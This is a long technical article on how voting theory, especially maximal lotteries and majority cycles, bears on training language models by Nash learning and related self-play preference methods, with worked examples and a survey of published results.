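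The same construction rules out any single answer in the first country. Whichever answer the rule selects, a majority prefers some other answer. Suppose we add a second country where everyone ranks those two answers above the third and a narrow majority favours the selected one. The selected answer then wins in both countries, but the other one wins in the combined population. Declaring a tie in the first country doesn't help, because population-consistency applies to each of the tied answers. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no non-probabilistic rule is both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent.

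The maximal lottery avoids the conflict because it differs between the two countries. Its probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the first, and it always picks the blunt verdict in the second. Population-consistency applies only when both groups have the same choice. If two groups share a maximal lottery, its expected margin against any rival is at least zero in each. Its expected margin in the combined population is a weighted average of those two margins, so it is also at least zero, and the lottery is maximal there too.

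### The theorem of Brandl, Brandt and Seedig

Brandl and colleagues combine population-consistency with *composition-consistency*, which concerns variants of an answer that everyone ranks next to each other. Adding variants of one answer must not change the probabilities of the other answers. The variants must also divide their combined probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Maximal lotteries have this property, which is why rewording gentle criticism left the probabilities of the blunt verdict and praise unchanged.

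Randomizing is not enough to satisfy the second part. *Random dictatorship* picks a person at random and gives her favourite answer, so in the novel example it gives the three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose there are two wordings of gentle criticism, and 60% of the population prefer the first, but the 35% who like gentle criticism best all prefer the second. Composition-consistency would divide the 0.35 into 0.21 for the first wording and 0.14 for the second, but random dictatorship gives all 0.35 to the second.

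A deterministic rule can satisfy either requirement but not both. The Borda count is population-consistent because it adds up scores, so an answer with the highest score in each of two groups also has the highest score when the groups are combined. But adding variants of an answer can change its result. Several Condorcet-consistent rules handle variants correctly but are not population-consistent.

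The proof that no deterministic rule satisfies both uses six small populations:

1. one third each rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B;
2. half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A;
3. half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A;
4. half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B;
5. half rank them A, B, C and half B, C, A;
6. half rank them B, A, C and half A, C, B.

Composition-consistency implies neutrality, and together they produce a three-way tie in each of the first four populations. In the fifth, B and C are next to each other in both rankings, so they count as variants. Everyone prefers B to C, which eliminates C, and people are evenly split between A and B, so A and B tie. In the sixth, A and C are the variants, C is eliminated in the same way, and A and B tie again.

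A and B are therefore among the tied winners in all six. By population-consistency, they are also tied winners in every population that mixes the six, whatever the proportions. These mixtures fill a region with positive volume in the space of all possible populations, so ties between A and B would be common, and small changes of opinion would often fail to break them. Brandl and colleagues exclude rules that produce such ties. Without this condition, a rule could satisfy both requirements by returning every answer that is not Pareto-dominated, but it would rarely narrow the choice to a single answer.

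A distribution avoids the contradiction in the first population. A deterministic rule can only declare a tie there, which leaves every choice open. The maximal lottery instead gives each answer a probability of exactly one third. In the fifth and sixth populations, no maximal lottery gives C any probability, so the six populations no longer have a choice in common.

The main theorem is that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both requirements. It also assumes that the choice varies continuously with opinion, that a lone voter choosing between two answers gets the one she prefers, that a mixture of two acceptable lotteries is itself acceptable, and that there are unlimited possible answers. Condorcet consistency follows from the theorem. If it is assumed instead, the part of composition-consistency about dividing probability among variants is unnecessary.

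Dropping either requirement allows other probabilities. For example, if we cube each majority margin before solving the game, the resulting rule is still Condorcet-consistent and handles variants correctly, but it fails population-consistency once there are four or more answers. Under this rule, the probabilities for the novel become about 0.78 for the blunt verdict, 0.05 for gentle criticism and 0.17 for praise.

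How much the theorem matters for an assistant depends mainly on how much developers need population-consistency. They have a reason to want it, because they routinely pool judgements from different groups of annotators. But they might reasonably accept that a compromise can change when new people join. In the two-country example, a majority of the combined population prefers praise, and the blunt verdict won in the first country only as the least bad option. Developers would see the result change when they merged the data, whereas a model that follows the lottery randomizes its advice every time somebody asks.

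### The no-show paradox

*Participation* is the requirement that no voter should get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies it when there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also found a deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation for four options and up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact minimum for four options.

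Here is a case with 11 people and four answers, W, X, Y and Z:

- two people rank them W, X, Z, Y
- four rank them X, Z, Y, W
- two rank them Z, Y, W, X
- three rank them Y, W, X, Z

X loses only to W, by 7 votes to 4, and every other answer has a heavier defeat. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all select X. Suppose two more people vote, both ranking the answers W, X, Y, Z. X's defeat by W grows to 9 to 4. Y's worst defeats, against X and Z, are both 8 to 5, and all three rules switch to Y. The newcomers prefer X to Y, so they would have got a better answer by not voting.

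The maximal lottery gives W, X and Y probabilities of 1/11, 7/11 and 3/11 before the newcomers arrive, and 3/13, 5/13 and 5/13 afterwards. If we draw one answer from each lottery, the newcomers prefer the later lottery's answer with probability 45/143, or about 31%. They prefer the earlier lottery's answer equally often, and otherwise the two answers are the same. By this measure, voting has neither helped nor harmed them.

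Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that newcomers never lose by this measure. Let p be the maximal lottery with the newcomers and q the one without them, and count margins in votes. The newcomers' margin for p over q equals the whole electorate's margin minus the original voters' margin. The electorate's margin is at least zero because p is maximal for the whole electorate, and the original voters' margin is at most zero because q is maximal for them, so the newcomers' margin is at least zero.

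Conversely, they prove that a rule must select maximal lotteries if it is Condorcet-consistent, satisfies participation in this sense for groups as well as individuals, and doesn't change its choice when every voter is duplicated. Condorcet consistency therefore does not require randomization by itself, but adding a strong enough form of participation does, and it also determines the probabilities.

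Joining lowers the newcomers' chance of getting one of their two favourite answers from 8/11 to 8/13, or from 73% to 62%. If they find W and X almost equally good and dislike Y and Z, they would have done better to stay away. Brandt and colleagues show that with at least 12 voters and four answers, no Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy a stricter form of participation that forbids this, even with randomization. If we instead weaken participation so that it forbids only cases where everyone in the absent group would be better off however strongly they felt, other rules satisfy it. One of them selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every answer the same probability.

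The paradox also needs at least four answers. Moulin showed that with three, minimax satisfies participation if it always breaks ties in the same fixed order, so he gives us no reason to randomize among just the three answers about the novel. A language model has far more than three possible replies. But annotators seldom decide whether to take part based on how the model will turn out. Participation matters to them more as a guarantee that adding their judgements to the data won't push the model away from what they prefer.

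### When the rival sees the reply

The first argument for the lottery, that no rival beats it on average, holds only if the rival chooses its answer before seeing which reply the model has drawn. The rival can use the model's probabilities to make that choice. If it could see the reply first, it would always choose an answer that beats that reply.

A randomly chosen person would then prefer the blunt verdict to its rival with probability 0.40, gentle criticism with probability 0.35 and praise with probability 0.25. The lottery's win rate is the average of these, weighted by how often it gives each answer:

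0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345.

| Policy | Worst case if the rival chooses before seeing the reply | Worst case if the rival chooses after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Always the blunt verdict | 40% | 40% |
| Always gentle criticism | 35% | 35% |
| Always praise | 25% | 25% |
| Equal chances | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 34.5% |

Every mixture's win rate in the last column is a weighted average of 40%, 35% and 25%, so none can do better than always giving the blunt verdict. Randomizing helps only if the rival must respond without knowing which answer was chosen. Pásztor and colleagues prove in general that a player gains nothing from randomizing if her opponent sees her choice before responding.

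Whether a deployed assistant's rivals can see its replies depends on who they are. In a blind comparison, two assistants answer the same prompt without seeing each other's replies and a person picks the better one, so the assumption holds. But an ordinary competitor may not exploit the model's probabilities. Against one that always offered praise, for example, gentle criticism would do better than the lottery.

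The assumption also holds in the mathematical game behind Nash learning, where the opponent is another policy whose reply is drawn independently. But the designers of the training method chose that rule, and it doesn't restrict users of the finished assistant. Someone who asks what to tell her friend can read the reply and then think of something she likes better, or ask another assistant to improve it. A critic can publish a reply that contains only praise and point out that 75% of people would have preferred gentle criticism, and it would be a weak defence to say that the assistant gives such replies only 30% of the time.

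In these cases the alternative comes after the reply, and the blunt verdict does better than the lottery. Stackelberg learning, Pásztor and colleagues' training method, assumes this order of moves. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, a model trained this way would always give the blunt verdict as its first reply about the novel.

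## How training carries the lottery into a language model

In Nash learning, unlike Stackelberg learning, randomizing pays off because the rival doesn't see the model's reply. Munos and colleagues state the objective as

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here π is the policy in training, π′ is any rival policy, and P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a reply drawn from π to one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate.

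For one prompt and a finite set of answers, the win rate rises with the expected majority margin, so by the minimax argument the solution is a maximal lottery. With many prompts, an unrestricted policy can solve each prompt separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can shift its answers to another.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the result to people who are indifferent between two answers, provided the objective counts each of them as half a vote for each answer. Annotators usually have to pick one answer. If the indifferent ones pick at random, their votes split evenly on average, which has the same effect as counting half votes. If they tend to pick the first answer, the data will favour it unless developers randomize the order.

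### What reward training does with the same votes

When annotators compare all pairs of answers about the novel equally often, gentle criticism gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it has the highest Borda count. A model that maximized this score as its reward, without a penalty, would always give gentle criticism, which is the least likely answer under the lottery. The 75% majority for gentle criticism over praise raises gentle criticism's Borda average, but in the game it makes the blunt verdict more probable.

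Small changes in the population can also sharply change the output of a reward-maximizing model. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people who each care about only one comparison. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the reward-maximizing model always gives answer 1. If they make up 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, it always gives answer 2. The Nash solution's probabilities for answers 1, 2 and 3 move only from 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 to 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35.

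In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) observed the contrast in simulated control tasks. They combined the preferences of several subpopulations so that no reward function could explain the combined preferences. Training with a reward model always produced a deterministic policy, while their self-play method consistently found the randomized solution.

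### Randomness from the penalty and from the cycle

In practice, developers add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and the penalty makes a model randomize even when there is no cycle. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π, it is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the replies y that π gives, where π_ref is the reference policy. The rival pays the same penalty, so the payoff becomes

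P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π, π_ref) + τ × KL(π′, π_ref),

where τ is the weight of the penalty. Against a fixed rival, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ).

At the solution, the rival is a copy of the model, so π replaces π′ in the formula. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent condition in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and note that exactly one policy satisfies it. The exponential is never zero, so the trained model can still give every reply that the reference policy could. The same is true of penalized reward training, where the reward r(y) replaces the win rate.

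Suppose there are only two answers, 70% of people prefer the first, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, that answer's win rate against the model is 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p), and the second answer's is 0.3p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is 0.2 for any p, so the odds in favour of the first answer are exp(0.2/τ). The model gives the first answer 88% of the time when τ = 0.1, and the odds rise to about 485 million to one when τ = 0.01.

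A narrow majority leaves more randomness. If 51% of people prefer the first answer, the difference in win rates is only 0.01, and even with τ = 0.01 the model gives that answer just 73% of the time. So a model may vary its advice without a majority cycle, because the vote is close or the penalty is strong. A strong penalty can have this effect even when a large majority prefers the same answer.

The two sources separate as the penalty weakens. These are the solutions for the novel example when the reference policy gives each of the three answers equally often:

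| Penalty weight τ | Nash learning: A, B, C | Reward training: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.65, 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.51, 0.21, 0.28 | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 |
| Limit as τ goes to 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 |

Win rates and Bradley–Terry rewards have different scales, so the same τ is not an equally strong penalty in both columns, and only the trend within each column matters. Reward training randomizes only because of the penalty, so it settles on gentle criticism as the penalty disappears. Nash learning stays random because it approaches the maximal lottery. If there were a Condorcet winner, Nash learning would settle on that answer.

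The reference policy also affects the proportions. Suppose the model begins by giving the blunt verdict 10% of the time, gentle criticism 60% and praise 30%. With τ = 0.1, the penalized Nash solution gives them 28%, 62% and 10% of the time, so gentle criticism remains the usual answer. With τ = 0.01, the proportions are 51%, 24% and 25%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model without preference training to a random dictatorship in which each writer's chance of being the dictator depends on how much text they contributed to the training data. On this view, the penalty pulls the policy towards what people tend to write, which may differ from what they prefer to read. One cannot infer the strength of the majorities from the probabilities 0.28, 0.62 and 0.10 without knowing the reference policy and τ.

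### Why self-play can circle the solution

A developer cannot write out the table of margins for every possible reply and solve it, so training has to approach the solution in steps. In *self-play*, the model competes against copies of itself. The simplest version replaces the model in each round with the best response to its current policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, that version never settles. If one model plays rock, the next plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the cycle repeats. Each option appears in a third of the rounds, so the average of all the models is the correct solution, but the latest model always plays a single option.

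For the novel, the same procedure gets even the average wrong. Praise is the best response to the blunt verdict, gentle criticism to praise, and the blunt verdict to gentle criticism. The models therefore cycle through the three answers, and each answer gets an average probability of one third, although the lottery gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The error arises because best responses depend only on which answer wins, not on the size of each majority.

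A penalty for leaving the reference policy is not enough to stop this. With τ = 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, the first best response about the novel gives gentle criticism 84% of the time. The next gives the blunt verdict almost every time, and the ones after that switch to praise and then back to gentle criticism. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generators, both warn that such greedy updates are unstable.

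Smaller steps avoid the sudden jumps but not necessarily the circling. A common rule, *multiplicative weights*, raises or lowers each option's probability according to its margin against the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current probabilities are r, p and s, the rule calculates

- rock: r × exp(η(s − p))
- paper: p × exp(η(r − s))
- scissors: s × exp(η(p − r))

and divides each by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. The number η is the step size.

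The product of the three probabilities measures how close the policy is to the solution, because it is largest when they are equal. The exponents add up to zero, so before the division by Z the product is still r × p × s. Z is at least 1, because the policy's average margin against itself is zero and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Dividing by Z therefore makes the product smaller unless the probabilities are already equal. As a result, the policy spirals away from the solution, playing mostly rock for a while, then mostly paper, then mostly scissors.

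The average over all the rounds still converges. After T rounds, rock's probability is its starting probability, r₁, multiplied by exp(η × the sum of rock's margins) and divided by all the values of Z. This probability cannot exceed 1, and each ln Z is at most η²/2, so rock's average margin over the policies in those rounds is at most

η/2 + ln(1/r₁)/(ηT).

The same bound holds for paper and scissors with their own starting probabilities. If all three options start at 0.25 or more, 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.02 lower the bound to about 0.017. No option can then beat the average policy more than 51% of the time, counting a draw as half a win, although the policy from the last round may be easy to beat.

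Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO). The result holds for any learning rule whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight goes to zero. They also show that SPO needs only one model, because the game is symmetric and two models that started alike and learned by the same rule would stay identical.

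### Which model the developer keeps

In SPO, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply's reward is its average win rate against the others. SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. Yue Wu and colleagues proposed SPPO, a method based on multiplicative weights whose guarantee also applies to the average.

A developer could use an average of policies by saving the model after every round and picking a saved model at random for each conversation, but storing that many large language models takes a lot of memory. Averaging the models' parameters instead produces a single network, but its probabilities generally differ from the average of the original models' probabilities. Munos and colleagues use this approximation in a variant called Nash-EMA.

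Munos and colleagues designed their main algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the last model converges. It trains the current model against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The pull towards the reference policy counteracts the tendency to spiral outwards, and they prove that the sequence of models approaches the penalized solution. The developer therefore doesn't have to save the earlier models.

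*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) uses the current model as the opponent and adds a second penalty for moving away from it in a single round. Its last policy also converges to the penalized solution, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/T. *Towards General Preference Alignment* applies a similar double penalty to image generators.

Extragradient methods, such as Zhou, Fazel and Du's extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), make a trial update, check how replies would fare against the trial policy, and use the result to update the original policy. When preferences form a cycle, the trial update indicates which answer is about to become the strongest, so the real update overshoots less. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the last policy of a deterministic extragradient method converges in a class of penalized games that includes the standard one.

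A method can converge to the solution of the penalized game without converging to the maximal lottery. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, a perfect run on the novel would end with probabilities of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. Horwitz and colleagues list Nash-MD, EGPO and magnetic preference optimization (MPO) among the methods for solving the penalized game.

Developers can get closer to the lottery by solving the penalized game, making its solution the new reference policy, and solving the game again. MPO updates its reference in this way. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines the game for an arbitrary reference policy, so the reference can change between rounds. In the novel example, with τ = 0.1 and exact solutions, the KL divergence of the lottery from the policy falls from 0.069 at the start to 0.038, 0.021 and 0.012 after one, two and three rounds.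 The original reference matters less with each round, which is a drawback if the developer added the penalty to preserve the model's fluency or earlier safety training.

The basic proofs assume that preferences are exact and that training can adjust the probability of each reply separately. In a language model, the replies share parameters, and the preference model makes mistakes, so the proofs support these algorithms but don't guarantee the result of a particular run.

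A model can also come close to the lottery's worst-case win rate without matching its proportions. Giving each answer about the novel with equal probability has a worst-case win rate of 46.7%, which is 3.3 percentage points below the lottery's. The solution at τ = 0.1 reaches 47.5%. A developer who measured only win rates could easily miss a difference that changes how often users receive the blunt verdict.

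### Training a model to name a colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured the proportions in a deliberately simple setting. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for its favourite colour and supplied the reply in the prompt up to the last word, so the model only had to add "red", "green" or "blue".

For each experiment, the researchers defined an imaginary population and generated 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours at random, drew a voter, and recorded which colour that voter preferred. They trained one copy of Gemma with standard RLHF, using another copy as the reward model, and a third copy with SPO. Neither policy was penalised for diverging from its reference.

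In the first experiment, two voters out of five ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red has the higher Borda score, because all five voters prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to either alternative. Both models behaved as the theory predicts. The RLHF model gave red and the SPO model gave blue, each with a probability close to 1. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue and the SPO model didn't change.

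The third experiment was the symmetric cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, where the RLHF model always answered green and the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time. The SPO result agrees with the maximal lottery, but several features of the training also favoured equal proportions:

- The researchers raised the entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more replies.
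- They made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours.
- They returned an equal mixture of the models from all the rounds, so the last model could have been circling.

In the first experiment, the model still settled on one colour despite these features when there was a Condorcet winner. In the symmetric cycle, however, a general push towards variety would produce the same result as the lottery. The RLHF model had no such push. It also trained for four epochs with batches of 16, compared with 30 epochs and batches of 128 for SPO, so the objective wasn't the only difference.

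An unequal cycle would distinguish the explanations. If 40% of the imaginary voters ranked the colours red, green, blue; 35% ranked them green, blue, red; and 25% ranked them blue, red, green, the majorities would match those in the novel example. A model that followed the maximal lottery would choose red 50% of the time, green 20% and blue 30%. A model encouraged only to vary its answers would choose each colour a third of the time, and one that copied the voters' first choices would choose red 40% of the time, green 35% and blue 25%. A thousand replies would be enough to tell these patterns apart.

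### Computing a lottery over 64 replies

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and compute a lottery when a prompt arrives. Their method, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

1. The base model writes 64 replies to the prompt.
2. A preference model estimates the win rate for each of the 2,016 pairs.
3. A linear program finds the maximal lottery over the 64 replies.
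4. The system draws its reply from that lottery.

The linear program calculates the right proportions directly, so no network has to be trained to reproduce them. A second version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates and returns their average. By a bound that Hosseini and colleagues prove, about 880 updates are enough to ensure that no rival mix of the 64 replies beats the average more than 51% of the time, as judged by the preference model.

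They tested both versions on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each reply with the dataset's reference answer. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as draws. The table gives win percentages, with each draw counted as half a win. The last column shows the results for a method that always returns the reply with the highest Borda score among the 64.

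| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

Choosing among 64 replies clearly helped, but the lottery added little. The deterministic Borda method came within about three points of it on every dataset, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts. Hosseini and colleagues explain that in 73.8% of the samples they checked, the Borda winner also beat every other candidate, so the lottery always chose that reply. They argue that the equilibrium still matters in the remaining cases, where the Borda method has no guarantee. But these scores measure performance against one reference answer, so they don't test whether randomizing protects against the strongest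 rival, as it is meant to.

They also compared the lottery with Nash training. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 34.2% on HelpSteer2 before any preference training. One epoch of Nash-MD with a penalty weight of 0.01 raised its score to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% with the same preference model and without changing the network. Training improved the score by less than half as much as Best-of-Nash did with 64 samples. A longer run might have done better, so the result doesn't show where Nash-MD would eventually settle.

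The lottery over 64 replies can differ from the lottery over all possible replies. Suppose the base model gives the blunt verdict about the novel only 1% of the time. A set of 64 replies has a 53% chance of containing no blunt verdict. Without one, gentle criticism beats praise, so the system always gives gentle criticism. When all three kinds of advice are present, the lottery gives the blunt verdict a probability of 0.5, gentle criticism 0.2 and praise 0.3. If gentle criticism and praise are always in the set, the overall probabilities are about 0.24 for the blunt verdict, 0.62 for gentle criticism and 0.14 for praise.

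A similar difficulty weakens the theoretical guarantee. Hosseini and colleagues bound a measure of the policy's disadvantage by three times the preference model's error, divided by the probability that the base model gives its rarest reply. The measure is zero at the solution and can't exceed 1. With an error of 0.05 and a rarest reply of probability 0.1, the bound is 1.5, which is too high to constrain the measure. Whole texts are usually far less probable than 0.1, although grouping them into a few kinds of advice might allow a more useful guarantee.

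### Win rates without proportions

Hosseini and colleagues report win rates but not the proportions in which their lotteries mix replies. Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summaries and also compared models by how often a judge preferred one model's output to another's. Such tests can show that a model performs better without showing that it randomizes correctly.

These papers compare a trained language model's proportions with a maximal lottery only for the colour cycle, which has three one-word answers, known preferences and equal predicted probabilities. To make the same comparison for advice, researchers would have to collect many replies to the same prompt, sort them by recommendation, and estimate a population's preferences among the recommendations. They would also have to compare the proportions with the penalized solution for the τ and reference policy used in training,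 and keep the sampling settings fixed, because changing the temperature after training alters the proportions.

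## How often no answer has majority support against all others

A model that has learned the maximal lottery randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner, so the amount of randomness its users would see depends on how often people's preferences produce no such winner.

Theory suggests that when there are three answers, it is uncommon for none to have majority support against both others. People can rank three answers in six ways, and Liu and colleagues simulated populations with every split among the six rankings equally likely. About 6% of the splits produced a majority cycle, and the exact probability is one in 16.

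The chance of a cycle rises with the number of answers. Suppose that m raters each rank n answers. Liu and colleagues prove that if m stays fixed while n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three raters this is n^(−1/2), so 100 times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely. With five raters it is n^(−2/3), and for larger odd numbers it approaches 1/n. For even numbers it is always 1/n, because a tie is enough to stop an answer from winning.

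A rough argument explains the result for three raters. An answer wins only if no rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If an answer is in the top fraction x of every list, any two raters both place about nx² rivals above it, so x cannot be much larger than 1/√n for a winner. The chance that a particular answer ranks that high on all three lists is around n^(−3/2). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the chance that one exists is around n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

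These are the probabilities when three raters rank the answers completely at random:

| Number of answers | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of at least one cycle among the answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three random raters, any three answers form a cycle one time in 18. A hundred answers can be divided into 33 separate groups of three, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^33, or about 15%. But a cycle among weaker answers doesn't make the model randomize, and the table shows that a winner still exists about a quarter of the time.

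### More raters instead of more answers

Earlier proofs of the rate assumed that every ranking was equally likely. Liu and colleagues extend it to the *Luce model*, in which each answer has a positive weight and better answers have larger weights. A rater ranks the answers from the top down, and at each step she picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight of the answers left. The rate holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of answers grows. The probability of a winner still goes to zero if a minority of raters have arbitrary rankings.

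However, the Luce model has no cycles in the underlying population. The probability that a rater places answer i above answer j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of answer i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If one answer has the largest weight, more than half of the population prefers it to each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. Nash learning with the true preference probabilities would always give that answer.

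The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. Suppose three answers have weights of 3, 2 and 1, so the population prefers the first to the second by 60 to 40, the second to the third by 67 to 33, and the first to the third by 75 to 25. A panel of three raters produces a cycle 3.3% of the time, while a panel of 101 produces one less than 0.1% of the time.

The more answers there are, the more raters are needed to identify the population's favourite reliably. If the best answer beats each of 100 rivals by 60 to 40 in the population, a majority of a 101-person panel will by chance prefer about two of those rivals to it, on average. With 1,001 people this almost never happens. Liu and colleagues keep the number of raters fixed and let the number of answers grow without limit. They argue that this fits language models because the raters are few and the possible replies are unlimited.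 That describes the data fairly, but a model trained on the panel's majorities could then randomize even when the population has a clear favourite. The resulting variety would reflect sampling error and would not preserve minority opinions.

If all the weights are equal, the chance of a cycle among three answers rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% as the number of raters grows. But the population is then evenly split on every pair, so chance decides each majority in the sample.

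The limits on the weights also matter because they exclude nonsense replies, by requiring every new answer to have some minimum appeal. A model can produce many nonsense replies, but adding them does not threaten a good answer, since almost nobody prefers them to it. The relevant number is therefore how many serious competitors an answer has. In the simulations that Liu and colleagues ran to check the rate, with 100 to 400 answers and three to six raters, the favoured answer had at most 1.65 times the weight of the others, so a rater would prefer it to any one of them no more than 62% of the time.

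The proven upper bound is also very loose. With three raters and equal weights, it doesn't fall below 100% until there are about 10^30 answers. The simulations and the table above are better evidence that the rate applies to realistic numbers of answers.

Small panels can also fail to show a cycle that exists in the population. In the novel example, three raters reproduce the cycle only if each holds a different ranking, which has probability 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21. The other 79% of panels have a Condorcet winner, because at least two of the three raters share a favourite. A panel of 101 people shows the cycle about 98% of the time. Whether a small sample shows a cycle is therefore weak evidence about the population.

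### When opinion has a structure

Real opinions are not random, and some patterns of opinion make cycles impossible however many answers there are. The best-known case is a single scale, such as left to right in politics or harsh to kind in feedback. Suppose everyone has a favourite position on the scale and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. If we line people up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite cannot lose to any other answer. The middle person and everyone to her right prefer it to any answer on its left, and together they make up more than half of the group. The same argument works for answers on its right. Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

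A few people who don't fit the scale won't necessarily cause a cycle. In the novel example, only the 25% who like praise best don't fit. If 15% of the population, all from this group, moved gentle criticism from last place to second, the blunt verdict would no longer have a majority over gentle criticism. The cycle would then disappear, even though the remaining 10% still wouldn't fit the scale.

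The guarantee requires a single scale. If people also disagree about how long or technical a reply should be, and those opinions don't line up with the first scale, cycles become possible again. Cycles should therefore be less common on questions where people disagree mainly along one dimension than on questions where they weigh several qualities differently.

Cycles occur among real voters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. But one documented case doesn't establish how often cycles occur, and choosing a prime minister is different from choosing advice.

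### Replies judged by other models

Most available measurements for language-model replies use other models as judges. Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one reward model for each quality and gave each reward model an equal vote. Verbosity and complexity counted against a reply. For each prompt in the validation set, they collected 20 replies, five from each of four models, and recorded which reply in each pair won the vote.

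They found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. Each reward model gives every reply a single score, so each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycles have the same form as the one about the novel. There were almost 19 million cycles in total, but nearly all of them must come from the 2.5% of prompts that had 1,000 or more. About 77% of prompts had fewer than ten. Five voters who ranked 20 replies at random would produce about 79 three-way cycles on average, so these judgements were much more orderly than random ones.

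The 57% does not estimate how often people's preferences form a cycle, because the voters are five qualities of a reply, and a person who cares about all five would weigh them against one another and reach a single judgement. The reward models are also inaccurate. On validation data, they agreed with the annotators' ordering 78% of the time for verbosity and 65% for complexity, but only 59% to 61% for the other three qualities, where guessing would be right half the time. Errors of that size can create cycles that the annotators' own ratings would not contain. The 57% also includes prompts with a cycle anywhere among the 20 replies, so some of those prompts may still have a Condorcet winner.

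The experiments with Best-of-Nash, a method that computes a lottery over 64 sampled replies, come closer to measuring how often a model would randomize. Hosseini and colleagues found that the Borda winner beat every other reply in 73.8% of the sets they checked, so at most 26.2% had no Condorcet winner. The true share could be lower, because a different reply may have beaten all the others in some of the remaining sets. If three people had ranked 64 replies at random, about 68% of sets would have had no Condorcet winner.

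Here too the judgements came from a trained preference model, which estimates each pair separately, and its estimates can be inconsistent. All 64 replies also came from the same language model and the same prompt, so many were probably close in quality, and small errors in the estimates can create a cycle among such replies. A lottery over them might change only the wording of the answer.

A cycle can also arise without disagreement between people, when a single judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pásztor and colleagues cite Dubois et al. (2024) and Xu et al. (2025) as evidence that language models' judgements contain cycles. Such a cycle may reflect the order in which the answers were presented, or a change in what the judge attends to from pair to pair. Nash training would still produce a model that randomizes, as it would for any other cycle.

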